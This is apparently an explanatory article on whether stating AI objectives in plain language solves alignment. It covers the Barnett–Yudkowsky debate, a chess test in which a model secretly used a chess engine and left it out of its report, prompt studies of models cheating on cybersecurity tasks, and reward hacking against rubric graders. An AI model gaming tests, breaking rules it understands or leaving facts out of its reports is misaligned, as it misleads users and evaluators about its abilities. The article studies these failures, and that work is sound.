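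According to Barnett, MIRI had presented it as hard both to specify an objective that reflects human values and to get an AI to pursue it. In a 2017 talk, for example, MIRI's Nate Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares blamed an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about. Yet GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Because anyone could ask it for those answers, a developer could describe an outcome to it and use the reply as a score. Barnett concludes that specifying the objective is easier than MIRI had suggested, and makes no claim about getting an AI to pursue it.

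Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He said the complexity of wishes mattered because all that detail had to get into what the AI wanted, which he considered much harder than getting it into what the AI could predict. Barnett objected that he had described MIRI's views on understanding the same way in his post. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that the essay concerns how much information human values contain and was never about what an AI could understand. Soares, whom Barnett quotes, also remembered the hard part as making the AI care.

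Both sides can be right about the history. In his talk, Soares treated a badly written objective as a difficulty, and Barnett quotes no one saying that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

The more useful disagreement is about how much GPT-4's judgment helps with alignment. In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early, but he saw no specific way for this to solve a major part of alignment. Another commenter pointed out that a program could also phone a random person and ask what is good, which is a short specification that nobody thinks solves the problem. A third commenter answered that a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

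In another comment, Vojta Kovarik accepted that existing models care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would survive in powerful systems under much more optimization pressure. A different commenter noted that the better a model understands the world, the less instruction it needs to pursue a goal, and that this applies equally to right and wrong goals. For example, a strong model can easily represent both "what would help this patient" and "what this patient will rate highly". If its training data consist of ratings, the second goal fits them at least as well as the first.

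### Where a proxy remains

Developers and users state objectives in language in three main ways, and each leaves a proxy somewhere.

| Use of language | What someone writes | Where the proxy is |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A request to a trained model | In the earlier training that taught the model how to respond to requests |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for a good answer | In the list, and in the verdicts of the model that applies it |
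| Training document | A description of how the model should behave | In the examples or scores that the developer derives from it |

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which the company uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It therefore relies on the model's understanding much more than a list of rules would. But a training algorithm can't optimize a document directly. Someone has to turn the document into examples for the model to imitate, or have a person or a model judge how well each response fits it.

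If a model does the judging, the document works much like a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces today's rubrics to Constitutional AI, an earlier method that guided training with one fixed set of principles for every task. There is little public evidence on how well such documents work, because outsiders can't compare the finished model with one trained the same way without the document. Researchers have tested instructions and rubrics more directly.

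### A chess test and the word "ability"

In November 2026 Minh Hoang repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra played chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test would measure the model's "ability" to play chess and to beat the best chess algorithms, and only a win would score. The model could access a chess engine, and the prompt did not prohibit using it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and did not mention it in its final report.

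Minh Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition of it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the definition, didn't touch the engine, and lost all five games. To find the smallest change that would work, Minh Hoang tried 41 wordings three times each, then tested the five most promising in ten new games each.

| Wording | Games in which Astra used the engine |
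|---|---|
| Original | 20 of 20 |
| Full definition of "your own ability" | 0 of 5 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are so small that a model using the engine 45% of the time would still avoid it in all five games about once in 20 attempts. But luck can't explain the drop from 20 out of 20, and testing on new games guards against the optimizer's curse that comes from picking the best of 41 wordings.

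Minh Hoang argues that the first result may have come from a fair reading of the prompt. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so tools could reasonably count as part of its ability. But, as Minh Hoang accepts, a test of chess ability normally implies that the player chooses the moves. Either way, it was specification gaming, because the test was meant to measure Astra's own play. The test is weak evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule. Once the wording was clear, Astra followed it even though this meant scoring nothing. Its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, because a user who read only the report would have overestimated its chess ability.

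Brendan Long, commenting on the post, objected that a user needs to know beforehand that a request will work. Minh Hoang found a good wording by watching games, trying alternatives and checking the results, which is also how designers repair a reward function. The repair took only one extra word, but someone had to notice the engine before making it.

Wording also mattered in an earlier study, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game by default, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

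### Telling models not to cheat

Kouremetis ran a larger study of wording, in which 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises under three prompts. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and listed some prohibited actions. The third gave a more detailed list and warned that the test was monitored and that any violation would mean automatic failure.

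| Prompt | Tasks on which models tried to cheat | Tasks solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Request to solve legitimately | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Detailed prohibition with a threat | 8.5% | 34.4% |

The instructions took almost no effort to add and did not reduce honest success. Some models that would have cheated early were apparently able to solve the exercise. Stricter wording helped even more on ImpossibleBench, the set of coding tasks with contradictory tests. Kouremetis notes that it cut cheating there from over 85% to as little as 1%.

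Part of the first drop may have occurred because the instruction made the task clearer, as in the chess test. Without it, the models had tools that could find the answer and no rule against using them that way. The 8.5% is harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because in seven cases under the strictest prompt, a model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. That prompt changed the incentive as well as the wording, so the drop from 18.6% to 8.5% could come from the threat or from the longer list.

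The models responded very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating on 15 of the 23 tasks to cheating on none, while Qwen3 Coder Next cheated on four under every prompt. In a summary published in July, Kouremetis counted four models in which an instruction increased cheating, but the full paper treats such rises as noise. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, and two runs of the same model could differ by about four tasks by chance. The largest rise was in Gemini 3 Flash, which went from cheating on seven tasks to 16 under the second prompt, then to none under the third.

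Kouremetis found no link between capability and cheating, but a rough check of the published results gives at most a hint that instructions work better on stronger models. Among the 11 models that passed the most exercises under the strictest prompt, the average cheating rate fell from 35% to 5.5%. Among the other 11, it fell from 31% to 11.5%. Much of the difference comes from Grok 4.20, without which the weaker group's final rate would be about 8%.

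Other evidence suggests that models often break instructions they understand. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models that cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users didn't want this, and rejected such strategies when asked about them. Kouremetis cites an evaluation in which Claude Sonnet 4 always agreed to follow a procedure and never did. But the UK AI Security Institute found that models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time. The models may have seen nothing wrong with what they did, or they may have been unwilling to admit it.

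### Rubrics as rewards

Using a language model's judgment as a reward comes close to testing Barnett's claim, because training then pushes another model to maximize that judgment. Developers do this for tasks with no automatic check, such as answering medical questions. Each question comes with a rubric, and a grading model decides which of its criteria an answer meets. In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, the reward is

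$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader says the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for mentioning a heart attack and 2 for a warning against driving. An answer that includes all three among 40 other claims, some of them false, scores 1. A short, accurate answer that omits the warning about driving scores 0.8.

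A reward like this can fail because the grader misapplies the rubric or because the rubric is incomplete. To tell these failures apart, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the answers against the same rubrics.

With the weak grader, the reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. At each check, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many errors, but of the same kinds, such as giving credit when a response met only one part of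 a two-part criterion.

The researchers also used the weak grader to train larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. Over this range, a stronger grader made much more difference than a stronger optimizer.

Training with a stronger grader didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. When the panel compared medical answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger grader to the original on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

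The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% for being correct or avoiding a fault. An author can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it could mislead or ramble. Similarly, the user of Yudkowsky's machine could not list every bad outcome to rule out in the burning building.

These results partly support Barnett. The panel could tell that the answers had become worse, but the rubric kept that judgment out of the reward. A developer might therefore do better to use a capable model's overall opinion as the reward. But no model had been trained on the panel's overall opinion, and the story-writing models trained on a language-model judge's general preferences ended up beginning nearly every story with the same line. The panel also consisted only of models, and the researchers trained each combination just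 once.

Faults in ordinary graders are hard to find because several biases usually operate together. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one bias at a time by giving a bonus for a harmless-looking feature, such as self-praise in an answer. In six of eight settings, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before this training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

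The model was slower to exploit a bonus for a rigid format, probably because it could produce the format only 66% of the time even when asked. It managed the other features at least 95% of the time. A more capable model would presumably have exploited that bonus sooner.

Developers have some partial remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never has a fixed list to exploit. This raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's faults in place, and tries to repair them before training starts.

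### What language leaves to the designer

Stating an objective in ordinary language saves people from spelling out most of what everyone takes for granted. Nobody has to tell a current model that a rescued mother should be alive, and telling an untrained model to complete laps was enough to fix its poor result in Boat Race. Specifying objectives gets easier in this respect as models understand people better, whether or not MIRI ever thought this was the hard part.

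The designer still has to settle questions that a sensible reader could answer either way, such as whether using a chess engine counts as ability. A capable model could help by asking which reading the designer intends, or at least by reporting which one it chose, but Astra did neither.

Stating an objective in ordinary language also can't ensure that a model acts on what it understands, because that depends on training. When another model scores the outputs during training using a rubric or a constitution, how well the objective keeps working depends largely on whether the grader improves as fast as the model it grades and whether anyone checks the results another way.
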